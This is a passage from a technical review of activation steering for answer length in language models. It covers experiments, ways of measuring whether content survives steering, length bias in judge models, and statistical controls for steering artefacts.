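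Sheng and colleagues built a steering vector from competition maths problems in five levels of difficulty. They recorded the activations at the token that opens the chain of thought, then subtracted the average for the easiest level from the average for each harder one. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were larger for harder problems. They averaged these differences and added the result at every layer and token, with coefficients from −0.2 to 0.2. On the maths problems, the number of reasoning tokens rose with the coefficient, while the final answer stayed about the same length.

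Moderate positive steering raised average accuracy over three maths benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in all five models in the main comparison. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, where the largest improvement was 5.8 points, equivalent to fewer than two problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, no model gained more than 0.7 points. The effects were larger and less favourable on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the number of reasoning tokens and accuracy at three coefficients.

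| Model | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 tokens, 5.7% | 6,998 tokens, 33.9% | 8,380 tokens, 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 tokens, 15.4% | 6,366 tokens, 50.8% | 5,137 tokens, 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 tokens, 17.4% | 5,881 tokens, 55.8% | 7,274 tokens, 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 tokens, 48.4% | 8,088 tokens, 60.6% | 9,863 tokens, 55.9% |

Strong negative steering pushed the first three models' accuracy below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so many of their outputs probably contained no usable answer. The 14-billion-parameter model reasoned less at +0.2 than with no steering, although the vector should have made it reason more.

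Negative steering raised the score of the end-of-thinking token, which ends the chain of thought, and positive steering lowered it. The score of the end-of-text token changed far less, which may explain why the final answer kept its length. Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the end-of-thinking token's score is a result of planning rather than a stopping effect. To test this, they multiplied that score by a constant without changing the activations. With a factor of 0.8, the 7-billion-weight model's reasoning on MATH500 grew from 3,393 tokens to 11,309, and accuracy fell from 92 per cent to zero. With a factor of 2, the reasoning shrank to 1,013 tokens, but the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell to 56 per cent.

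These failures don't rule out the stopping account. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers a score of 30 by 6, lowers a score of 10 by 2, and raises a score of −5 by 1. The change therefore varies from token to token in a way that steering's effect may not. A stop-token bias, which adds the same amount to the score at every step, would be a fairer comparison. Sheng and colleagues also report that positive steering raised the scores of words associated with reflection, but the change for "Wait" was less than one ten-millionth, too small to matter.

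The 5,795-token answer shows that ending the chain of thought may not end the reasoning. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) found the same problem with methods that cut reasoning short by inserting the end-of-thinking token. Models often kept reasoning and correcting themselves in the final answer, then produced the token a second time. Increasing later tokens' attention to the inserted token made this less common and shortened the answers. So a model's state can still favour more reasoning after the token appears. A vector that changes the activations might be able to alter that state, while a change to one score can't.

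Even if the planning account is right for these models, the plan may not be about length. Sheng and colleagues built their vector from easy and hard problems, so adding it may make the model process an easy problem as if it were hard, and therefore reason for longer, as it does on hard problems.

### Why successful steering doesn't show use

Steering can show that a direction affects answer length, but not that the unsteered model uses that direction to control length. Suppose the residual stream's value along some direction is always 0 in ordinary use, and each unit added to it lowers the end-of-text score by 1. A vector that adds 2 to this value will reliably lengthen answers, but the unsteered model never controls length this way because the value never varies. To show that the model uses a direction, an experiment has to study the variation that occurs without steering.

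Ablation removes that variation. For a direction u of norm 1, the program subtracts the activations' projection onto it:

h' = h − (h · u)u

If answer length still responds normally to the prompt after the direction is removed, the model doesn't depend on that direction to control length. But setting the projection to zero can itself change the activation a lot. In the first section's toy example, where h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), it gives (0.8, −0.6), the same result as steering with a coefficient of −2. Replacing the projection with its average over many prompts changes the activation less. If the model does depend on the direction, this replacement should reduce the difference in length between answers to prompts that ask for brevity and answers to prompts that ask for detail.

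A change in average length after ablation is weaker evidence. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that removing a direction associated with empathy from a Gemma model led to replies averaging 66 words, compared with 100 for removing random directions. Expressing empathy takes words, so removing the direction could shorten replies even if the direction has nothing to do with length itself.

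Patching can test whether the direction is enough to carry the information. The program runs the model on a request for a detailed answer, records the projection onto u, and pastes only that projection into a run on the matching request for a brief answer:

h' = h + [(h_detailed − h) · u]u

If the brief answer grows by most of the difference in length between the two answers, the information that controls length lies largely along u. If it barely grows, but pasting in the whole residual stream does lengthen it, the information lies in other directions. The model produces the pasted value itself, whereas a steering coefficient is picked by hand.

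Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their steering results don't show whether the unsteered model uses the length estimate, and they name patching and ablation as the missing tests. Dunefsky and colleagues came closest to running these tests, but they patched all the activations at a token, so their experiments don't identify a single direction that holds the target.

### Is there a verbosity direction?

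The phrase "verbosity direction" suggests that a model represents verbosity along one line, with terse at one end and wordy at the other. This picture depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent high-level concepts as directions. On this view, a larger coefficient gives more of the same concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both. Hewitt used an optimiser to find a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different coefficients. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

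This is possible because the layers after the vector are nonlinear. Many networks use the function ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that later layers compute

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

where x is the distance the vector moves the activations. The result is 1 at x = 2 but 0 at x = 4. A behaviour that depends on this quantity would appear at the smaller coefficient and vanish at the larger one, where a different combination could produce some other behaviour.

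One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with this strange property, and a difference in means between verbose and terse answers may not have it. Hewitt replies that an average of activations isn't clearly more natural than an optimised vector, and that optimised vectors steer better. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. The reply is fair for the general hypothesis. But the experiments show only that the effect can happen, and they don't measure how often it happens with vectors built in the usual ways. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The gradual shortening that Stolfo and colleagues saw suggests that a conciseness vector can behave linearly over a useful range.

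Even a vector that works smoothly may not match how the model represents the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. He split each vector into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of simpler features. If the vectors encoded their concepts, the matching features should have been among the main parts, but they appeared in the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, no more often than by chance. This could be because the autoencoder's features are a poor guide to the model's concepts, but the result is still a reason not to infer what a vector represents from its effect on the model's output.

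A "verbosity vector" is therefore best understood as one that changes answer length in a particular model, at a particular layer and over a tested range of coefficients. Doubling the coefficient may do something other than add words, and combining the vector with one for a friendlier tone may produce answers that are neither longer nor friendlier.

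## Does the content survive?

The length ratio doesn't show whether a longer answer adds detail or padding, or whether a shorter one is concise or lacks a step the reader needs. Finding out requires comparing what the answers contain.

### Counting claims

The most direct comparison splits each answer into separate claims. Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg, and the unsteered model writes:

> Lower the egg into boiling water, cook it for eight minutes, then cool it in cold water.

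This answer makes three claims: the egg goes into boiling water, it cooks for eight minutes, and it then goes into cold water. A padded version is:

> To boil an egg, lower it into boiling water, cook it for eight minutes, then cool it in cold water.

And a detailed one:

> An egg lowered into boiling water takes eight minutes to cook. Six minutes gives a runny yolk and ten a firm one. Older eggs peel more easily. Above 2,000 metres, eggs need another minute or two because water boils at a lower temperature there.

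The answer can also get shorter in two ways. A concise version is:

> Eight minutes in boiling water, then cold water.

And an incomplete one:

> Lower the egg into boiling water and cook it.

In the table, every word and punctuation mark counts as one token. "Claims kept" means the claims in the unsteered answer that the new version still contains.

| Answer | Tokens | Claims kept | Claims added | Claims per 100 tokens |
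|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Padded | 50 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed | 50 | 2 of 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Concise | 10 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Incomplete | 10 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 10 |

The padded and detailed answers are the same length, but padding cuts the density from 15 to 6 claims per 100 tokens, while the detailed answer adds five new claims and its density hardly changes. Density doesn't show that the detailed answer leaves out the cold water, so you also need the number of claims kept. Density alone would be badly misleading for shortened answers, since the reply "Eight minutes." has the highest density, 33, but keeps only one of the three claims.

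Only correct claims should count as kept or added, and false ones should be counted separately. The count of false claims matters most when steering lengthens answers, because verbose answers are often less accurate, as Borisov and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Claims should also be checked for relevance, since a true but irrelevant sentence would raise the density of correct claims without making the answer more useful.

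The counts depend on how finely someone splits the text, since the sentence about runny and firm yolks could be one claim or two. The same person or model should split every version, without knowing which ones were steered. The experiment also needs a second unsteered answer as a baseline, because two sampled answers to the same prompt rarely make the same claims. If that second answer keeps 80 per cent of the first one's claims, a steered answer that keeps 75 per cent has lost little more than an unsteered one would.

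Claim counts work poorly for fiction. In the film-plot example, each coefficient produced a different story, so almost no claims survived, even though every version was a plot that fit the prompt.

### Checklists written from the prompt

Stolfo and colleagues used a method that also works for stories. They gave GPT-4o each request without its length or format instruction and had it write up to five yes/no questions about what a good response would do. For an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question was whether the essay gives the political, social and economic context. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each response, with a reason for each answer. The quality score is the share of questions answered "yes", averaged over all requests.

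They applied this to 100 of Phi-3's responses with the conciseness vector at a coefficient of 20, the setting that cut the film plot to a quarter of its length. The quality score fell. It also fell when they left the model unsteered and gave it written limits ranging from one to five sentences, and tighter limits lowered it more. Stolfo and colleagues show the changes in a chart without stating the numbers, and describe the loss from steering as reasonable compared with the loss from written limits. Some loss is inevitable with this score, because GPT-4o isn't told that a short response was wanted and complete responses do better on many of its questions.

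A checklist can detect omissions, and also errors if one of its questions covers them. One steered answer listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original thirteen American colonies, and its score fell from 0.8 to 0. But a five-question scale is coarse. For example, the score of a steered limerick that read well but had the wrong rhyme scheme fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

The checklist barely penalizes padding, because the padded egg answer passes every content question that the unsteered one passes. Extra detail raises the score only if a question covers it. Writing one question for each claim in the unsteered answer would make the score a count of the claims that the steered answer keeps, which is a better measure of what steering removed.

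### Overlap and compression

An older approach, which needs no judge, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference text, usually a summary written by a person. The ROUGE metrics, a standard choice for summaries, count shared words or phrases. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. Omissions lower recall. Precision falls when an answer contains padding, but also when it contains useful detail that the reference lacks, so a low precision score doesn't show which of these was added.

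Overlap also depends on wording rather than meaning. Take the reference "Heavy rain closed the bridge on Monday." The sentence "Heavy rain never closed the bridge on Monday" contains all seven of its words but means the opposite. "A storm shut the crossing at the start of the week" means much the same as the reference but shares only the word "the". A steering vector that changes a model's phrasing will therefore appear to remove content, especially if the unsteered answer is the reference.

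Borisov and colleagues' ConCISE metric measures padding without a reference answer. A program compresses an answer in three ways: rewriting it, extracting parts of it and pruning words. A judge model then checks that the meaning and the names survive. The more text the program can remove, the more redundant the answer was. This would expose the padded egg answer, but the incomplete one would pass as concise because it has little left to remove.

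### Asking readers

People can notice problems that a checklist omits, but the result depends on what they are asked to rate. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. The texts came from a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, steered towards six emotions at eight coefficients from 0 to 0.35. The coefficients are small because the vectors were added at every layer. Participants rated how strongly each text expressed each emotion and how comprehensible it was, on scales from 0 to 7. For most emotions, comprehensibility declined only above a coefficient of about 0.15.

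An answer can be comprehensible and still leave out something the reader needs, as "Lower the egg into boiling water and cook it" leaves out the cooking time. To find omissions, an experiment would have to show readers the request and ask whether they could act on the answer, or show them both answers and ask what one of them lacks.

One reader per answer isn't enough. In Diallo and colleagues' study, a single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.43 for five of the six emotions, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging ten people's ratings raised this to between 0.71 and 0.87. Human and automatic scores had an average correlation of 0.78, but that was for the strength of the emotions. For comprehensibility, the study reports only that the human ratings and the model's ratings began to fall at about the same coefficient. Neither result shows that an automatic judge can replace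 readers in checking for missing content.

### Checking the final answer

When a question has one right answer, a program can check whether the steered model still gives it. Of the tests of content, this one takes the fewest resources and is the least ambiguous, but it checks only the final answer. A maths solution that ends with the right number gets full marks even if half its explanation is missing or it restates the problem three times.

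The program that reads the answers can also introduce errors. Bhandari and Wade found that theirs had failed to recognise some answers that ended in a bare number. When they corrected it, 1,644 answers from their sentiment experiments changed from wrong to right. A brevity vector may well make bare numbers more common, and a faulty program would then make the model seem less able when it had only dropped the words "The answer is".

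The generation cap can distort the score in the other direction. Bhandari and Wade allowed 512 tokens for each maths solution and marked unfinished ones wrong. Some of the apparent drop in accuracy under a lengthening vector may therefore come from sound solutions that were cut off at the cap.

### Likelihood under the unsteered model

Another check measures how natural the steered text is for the original model. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered two models, one of them Llama-3.3-70B, towards honesty and compassion while the prompt told them to be dishonest or dismissive. They then computed the cross-entropy

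H = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

where yₜ is the token at position t of the steered answer, T is the number of tokens scored and P is the unsteered model's probability. Lower values mean more natural text. They scored only the first 50 tokens, so that answers of different lengths would be comparable.

For length steering, a 50-token window would leave out the recaps and offers of help that tend to come at the end. Scoring the whole answer creates a different problem, because stopping early makes a short answer improbable under the unsteered model. Suppose that model gives the end-of-text token a 1 per cent chance at the point where a ten-token answer ends. That token adds 4.6 to the total negative log-probability, or 0.46 to the average per token. In a 100-token answer, it would add only 0.05 to the average.

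A different choice of prompt can avoid this problem. Herbster and colleagues computed P with a prompt that asks for the desired behaviour, rather than the prompt the steered model had received. For brevity, one could score the steered answer as a response to the same question plus a request for a short answer. A low cross-entropy would then mean that the text resembles what the model writes when asked to be brief.

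Natural text can still be wrong or incomplete, and repetitive text scores well, as it did in the sweep by Merzouk and colleagues. When choosing layers for their format and word vectors, Stolfo and colleagues therefore rejected any setting at which some outputs had suspiciously low perplexity (e^H) under GPT-2. They acknowledge that this check can miss factual errors and faulty logic.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

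Many of these checks use a language model as the judge. Some judges rate longer answers higher, a tendency known as length bias, which makes verbosity vectors look harmless and brevity vectors look damaging.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how large the effect of length could be. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline scores 50 per cent against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3 per cent when the researchers told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 per cent when they told it to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. Some of this difference may not be bias, because the detailed answers may have been better in some respects.

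More recent studies seem to contradict each other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences. The correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, so length explained at most about one ten-thousandth of the variation in verdicts.

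Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer expanded on the other without adding new facts and was about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Norman and colleagues also tested all five judges, so the results can be compared.

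| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Llama looks unbiased in one test and strongly biased in the other, probably because the MT-Bench answers differ in many ways besides length. If one answer is plainly better, a mild preference for longer answers won't change the verdict, and if the shorter answers in a set happen to be better, the preferences for length and quality can cancel out. When the content is the same, length can affect the verdict more. Steered and unsteered answers come from the same model and may differ mainly in length, so Soumik's test is closer to a steering comparison. But it has only 50 pairs, so the standard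 error of the score can be as large as 0.14, and GPT-4o and Claude may have no preference either way.

The same judges did much better at recognising missing content. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a comprehensive answer to about 40 per cent of its length, and the judges preferred the complete version 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Those cuts were large, so a judge that notices them could still overlook one missing step.

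Formatting affected the judges even more than length did. Four of the five judges strongly favoured text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content. On a subset of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 per cent of the time. A vector that makes lists more common could therefore raise a judge's score without improving the content, so it makes sense to strip the formatting before judging. Length is harder to correct for, and none of the prompting strategies that Soumik compared reduced the length preference in all the judges. Anyone who uses a judge to evaluate steering should first test it on padded and truncated versions of their own answers.

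### Correcting the score for length

Dubois and colleagues correct for length after the judging. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ[model + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction]

Here σ is the logistic function, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the fitted strength of the length effect. The model term reflects the difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions with ΔL set to zero.

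Suppose two models are equally good, so that the model and instruction terms are both zero, and φ is 1. If one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the predicted win rate is 68 per cent. At three standard deviations, the win rate is only 73 per cent. Setting the length difference to zero gives 50 per cent in both cases.

With this correction, the baseline scored 41.9 per cent with the concise prompt and 51.6 per cent with the detailed one, compared with 22.9 and 64.3 per cent without it. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

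Herbster and colleagues compared steered Llama-3.3-70B with the unsteered model using length-controlled win rates. Controlling for length mattered because steering towards compassion with a large fixed coefficient lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Adding a fixed vector to every token lowered the win rate even at the coefficients selected as best. The method that best preserved the model's general abilities steered only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary, by an amount that depended on their distance from it.

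The correction is less trustworthy when the steering targets length. If every steered answer is much shorter than its unsteered partner, the data contain no pairs of equal length, and the regression has to extrapolate to that case. The correction can also hide omissions by attributing an answer's low quality to its length. Dubois and colleagues realised that a developer could exploit this by deliberately truncating a model's worst answers, and they added a mild penalty on φ to prevent it. A brevity vector that removes necessary content creates the same pattern, even when nobody intends to cheat.

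The correction can also take away credit that a longer answer deserves. Borisov and colleagues cite an analysis that found longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Its proposed alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference of similar length. For steering, this would mean comparing a shortened answer with an equally short unsteered one, which tests whether the steered answer is good for its length. It wouldn't show how much content the shortening removed, so the count of claims kept is still necessary.

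### Accuracy at a matched effect

Comparing the side effects of steering in two models is only fair if the steering has had a similar effect in both. *Steering Under Compression* therefore compares accuracy at a matched effect. For each run, it sets a target length

target = L₀ + f (Lₑ − L₀)

where L₀ is the median length without steering, Lₑ is the median farthest from it at any coefficient, and f is a fraction, initially 0.5. The capability cost is the accuracy without steering minus the accuracy at the coefficient that reaches the target. If the cost in the 16-bit version of the model exceeded 10 percentage points, Bhandari and Wade tried fractions of 0.4 and then 0.3. They excluded runs that exceeded the limit at all three.

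The accuracy test used 200 grade-school maths problems with written reasoning, because an earlier multiple-choice test added the vector only once. If that single addition shifts the scores of the possible answers by similar amounts, their order stays the same and accuracy doesn't change.

When a model writes out a solution, later tokens read the altered activations through attention, and the model also builds on any wrong word it has already written. If steering gave each token a 0.1 per cent chance of an error that ruins the answer, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points on a test with one-token answers, but 26 per cent of 300-token solutions would go wrong.

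The target length caused a second problem, because Bhandari and Wade counted the median as zero wherever every answer failed. Qwen's median was 203 tokens without steering and 258 at the strongest coefficient with few failures. Zero is much farther from 203 than 258 is, so zero became the "maximum effect". Half of that effect is

203 + 0.5 × (0 − 203) = 101.5 tokens

A search for a moderate lengthening therefore targeted answers half the normal length. The curve passes through 101.5 only on the line between the last coefficient at which some answers finished and the first at which none did. Across all the models and precisions, every target with f = 0.5 fell between two such coefficients. The measured losses reflected this, averaging 53 percentage points where at least 30 per cent of answers failed at a neighbouring coefficient, compared with 8 points where fewer than 5 per cent did.

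Excluding coefficients with more than 10 per cent failures removes the zero before the calculation. For Qwen, the maximum is then 258 tokens and the target is 230.5, well within the range where the model still works. Before this change, none of the five 16-bit runs for Qwen or Llama met the 10-point limit, and only one of Mistral's and two of Gemma's did. Afterwards, three to five runs per model met it. The table gives the losses for the 16-bit models.

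| Model | Accuracy without steering | Cost of lengthening (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.7% | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5% | 2.3 |

These accuracy losses are small partly because the effect is small. Qwen's target is only 14 per cent longer than its usual answer. The 10-point limit also excludes, by design, the 16-bit runs that lost the most accuracy. This matters for Mistral and Llama, where some runs still failed to meet the limit. The figures are also imprecise. Accuracy on 200 problems has a standard error of about 2 points at Qwen's level, or 0.9 when averaged over five runs, so Qwen's loss could be zero. Bhandari and Wade also had to interpolate accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, because they had measured it two to four steps away from the repaired coefficient.

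Llama is the least predictable of the four. With its weights stored in 8 bits, lengthening its answers lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs, so accuracy probably barely changed in some runs and fell sharply in others. In Mistral, storing the weights in 4 bits lowered accuracy more than lengthening did. Accuracy fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent before any steering, so measuring only the further drop from that lower baseline would leave out most of the loss.

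All these figures are for lengthened answers. Bhandari and Wade did not measure accuracy for shortened answers, because in every model the output collapsed before it reached even the smallest target.

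## How can one show that the effect is not an artefact?

A vector can make answers longer for reasons unrelated to verbosity. The table lists each alternative explanation with a control that tests it.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any push of this size changes length | Random vectors with the same norm, several draws |
| Any vector that disturbs the output this much changes length | Random vectors scaled to cause the same divergence on unrelated prompts |
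| The extraction procedure gives such a vector whatever the labels | The same procedure with shuffled labels |
| The vector only changes when the model stops | A constant added to the end-of-text score that gives the same mean length |
| The steering code changes something else | A run with a coefficient of zero |
| The vector damages the model, and the damage changes length | The reversed vector |
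| The chosen setting was lucky | Prompts not used to choose it |

Most of the evidence on these controls comes from vectors for other behaviours, such as honesty and sycophancy. Length is harder to control for because almost any disturbance can change where a model stops.

### Random vectors of the same size

One makes a norm-matched random vector by drawing each entry from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to the steering vector's norm. One then adds it at the same layer and tokens as the steering vector, with the same coefficient. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two is typically within about 0.016 of zero.

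Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 or 8 billion weights towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj chose layers and coefficients on one set of questions, kept them fixed, and then measured how far the probability of the target answer moved in the intended direction on new questions. Over 109 settings, the learned vectors moved it by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The table compares them with three kinds of control vector, each drawn 20 times per setting.

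| Control | Average gain (percentage points) | Settings where the learned vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Same norm | 0.1 | 96% |
| Same divergence on unrelated prompts | 0.3 | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 | 72% |

So adding a vector of the right size isn't enough to change these behaviours. But the model only chose between two answers to each question, so it couldn't ramble or stop early. The averages are also near zero partly because some random vectors favour the target answer and others favour the opposite one. Changes in length may not cancel out. If random vectors tend to make a model repeat itself, for example, most of them will lengthen its answers.

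A random vector did shift the outcome in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The experiment steered OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote stories, to change the share of events that alter relationships between characters. At the second-highest strength, adding the learned vector raised this share by 17 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. But the random vector also lowered the share. Stories without any events counted as zero, so broken output may partly explain this drop. The experiment used only one random vector, so it can't show whether such vectors generally lower the share or this one happened to.

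The number of draws also limits the p-value. If k of B random vectors have at least as large an effect as the learned one,

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With one draw, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. With six it is 0.14, and with 20 it is just under 0.05.

Random vectors can also reveal a biased choice of prompts. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B away from deception and examined the prompts on which the unsteered model had fabricated answers. Two learned vectors made 97 and 86 per cent of these answers honest, but random vectors also made 35 per cent of them honest. Over all the prompts, however, no random vector at that strength changed the average fabrication score by more than about 4 points out of 100. This is probably regression to the mean. If you select prompts because their answers are extreme, anything that changes the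 answers will tend to make them less extreme. Similarly, if a study tests a brevity vector only on prompts with unusually long answers, random vectors would appear to shorten those answers too.

### Equal size is not equal disruption

A random vector can disturb the model far less than a learned vector of the same norm. Luikham added both kinds of vector to layers 19 to 32 and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. The perplexity without steering was 4.81.

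| Size of coefficient | Random vectors | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 to 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 to 5.3 | 7.3 to 65 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 13 to 11,146 |

At a steering strength of 1.5, even the least disruptive learned vector raised perplexity to more than twice the level of any random vector. So if a verbosity vector lengthened answers at that strength and random vectors of the same norm didn't, the difference could be due entirely to the verbosity vector's greater disruption of the model.

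A fairer control scales each random vector until it changes the model's output as much as the steering vector does on unrelated prompts. The usual measure is the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token probabilities. For small coefficients, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the approximation

divergence ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where c is the coefficient, v is the vector, and F is a matrix that describes how strongly the output responds to a push in each direction. Matching the norm fixes the size of v but not vᵀFv, so two vectors of equal norm can have very different effects on the output. The formula also makes calibration quick, because the divergence grows with the square of the coefficient. If the verbosity vector causes a divergence of 0.1 and a random vector causes 0.025 at a coefficient of 8, the next value to try is 16. The divergence then has to be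 measured again, since the approximation fails for large coefficients.

Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and scaled 320 random vectors to a divergence of about 0.1. No random vector had as large an effect as the learned vector, but their average effect was 26 per cent as large. A random vector and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn, so any effect that changes sign with the vector cancels out in this average, leaving only a shift that occurs whichever way the model is pushed. Raj found almost no such shift with vectors matched on 48 unrelated prompts, so the shift seems to depend on the model and the outcome.

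Unrelated prompts are harder to find for verbosity than for sycophancy. A chemistry question has little to do with sycophancy, but the answer to any question can be longer or shorter. One solution is to measure the divergence in the middle of existing sentences, where the end-of-text token is very improbable. Another is to remove that token from both sets of probabilities, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and match the vectors on the remaining divergence. The control vectors then disturb the wording as much as the verbosity vector does, but can differ from it in how they affect when the answer ends.

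### Shuffled labels

Part of a vector's effect may come from the extraction procedure, such as the kind of text averaged or the token position recorded. To test this, researchers swap the two sides of each contrast pair with probability one half, recompute the difference in means, and rescale it to the original norm. The texts, positions and formula stay the same, but the distinction between verbose and terse should disappear.

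Shuffling the sides of the pairs often doesn't remove the original direction. In the earlier example, the pairs about football and cooking have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a mean of (3, 0). The four ways to keep or swap the sides give means of (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−3, 0). Half of these shuffled vectors are the original or its exact reverse.

Luo and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3-14B. A quarter of their 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the learned vector. Four had a larger effect than the learned vector, and all four had a similarity of at least 0.80 with it. Because of those four, the learned vector's p-value was 0.016 after correction for multiple tests, above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

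They also give a number that predicts how much the shuffled vectors will overlap with the original:

A = √(average of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

Here dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, and u is the unit vector in the direction of the mean difference. If all the pairs differ along the same line, A is 1 and every shuffled vector lies on that line too. In the two-pair example, A is 0.95, and in Qwen3-14B it was 0.61. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the shuffled vector's component along u shrinks at the same rate as the whole vector.

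A learned vector can therefore fail the shuffled-label test simply because some of the shuffled vectors are nearly identical to it. This may be why Raj's learned vectors did worst against shuffled labels, exceeding the 97.5th percentile in only 53 per cent of settings for Llama 3.1 8B. A verbosity vector could also overlap heavily with its shuffled versions, because verbose and terse texts probably differ along a strong shared direction. Swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs reduces the overlap, and in the two-pair example leaves only (0, 1) and (0, −1).

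Plotting each control vector's effect on length against its cosine similarity with the learned vector also helps. If a shuffled vector nearly at right angles to the learned one changes length just as much, that is evidence against the verbosity vector, which the same result from a near-copy would not be. The plot also shows how precisely the experiment has located a direction. In Qwen3-14B, control vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 had 73 per cent of the learned vector's effect, and those with a similarity of about 0.7 had 91 per cent. A learned vector can therefore change length more than every random vector does, even though many other directions would work almost as well.

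### A change in stopping alone

A vector could pass all these tests even if it only changed the probability of the end-of-text token. As a control, researchers generate answers without the vector and instead add a constant to that token's score at every step. They adjust the constant on separate prompts until the mean length matches that of the steered answers. The rate of termination failures should match too.

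The two sets of answers now have the same average length, so any remaining difference is in the text. Suppose an unsteered answer has 200 tokens and makes ten claims, spread evenly. A constant that makes the model stop at 100 tokens keeps about five of them. If the steered answer also has 100 tokens but keeps eight, the vector has condensed the text, which stopping earlier can't do. If it keeps five and breaks off before the conclusion, a change in stopping explains the result. For lengthened answers, one can compare the text up to the point where the unsteered answer ended. If steering only adds material after that point, the constant would have had the same effect.

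A quicker check is to remove the part of the vector that acts directly on the token's score. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, did this with a vector that makes models explain things by analogy. About 10 per cent of the vector's norm came from the direction of the token "Imagine", and at large coefficients the output collapsed. Xu removed that part with

v_clean = v − (v · d)d

where d is the direction that raises the token's score, scaled to a norm of 1. For a verbosity vector, d would be the direction for the end-of-text token. In the first section's toy example, the formula turns the vector (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.2, 0.4). Adding this vector leaves the end-of-text score unchanged at every coefficient, so the entire effect on length disappears. A real model is less clear-cut. If the effect disappears, the vector worked mainly by acting directly on that token, but if it survives, later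 layers may still be changing the token's score indirectly.

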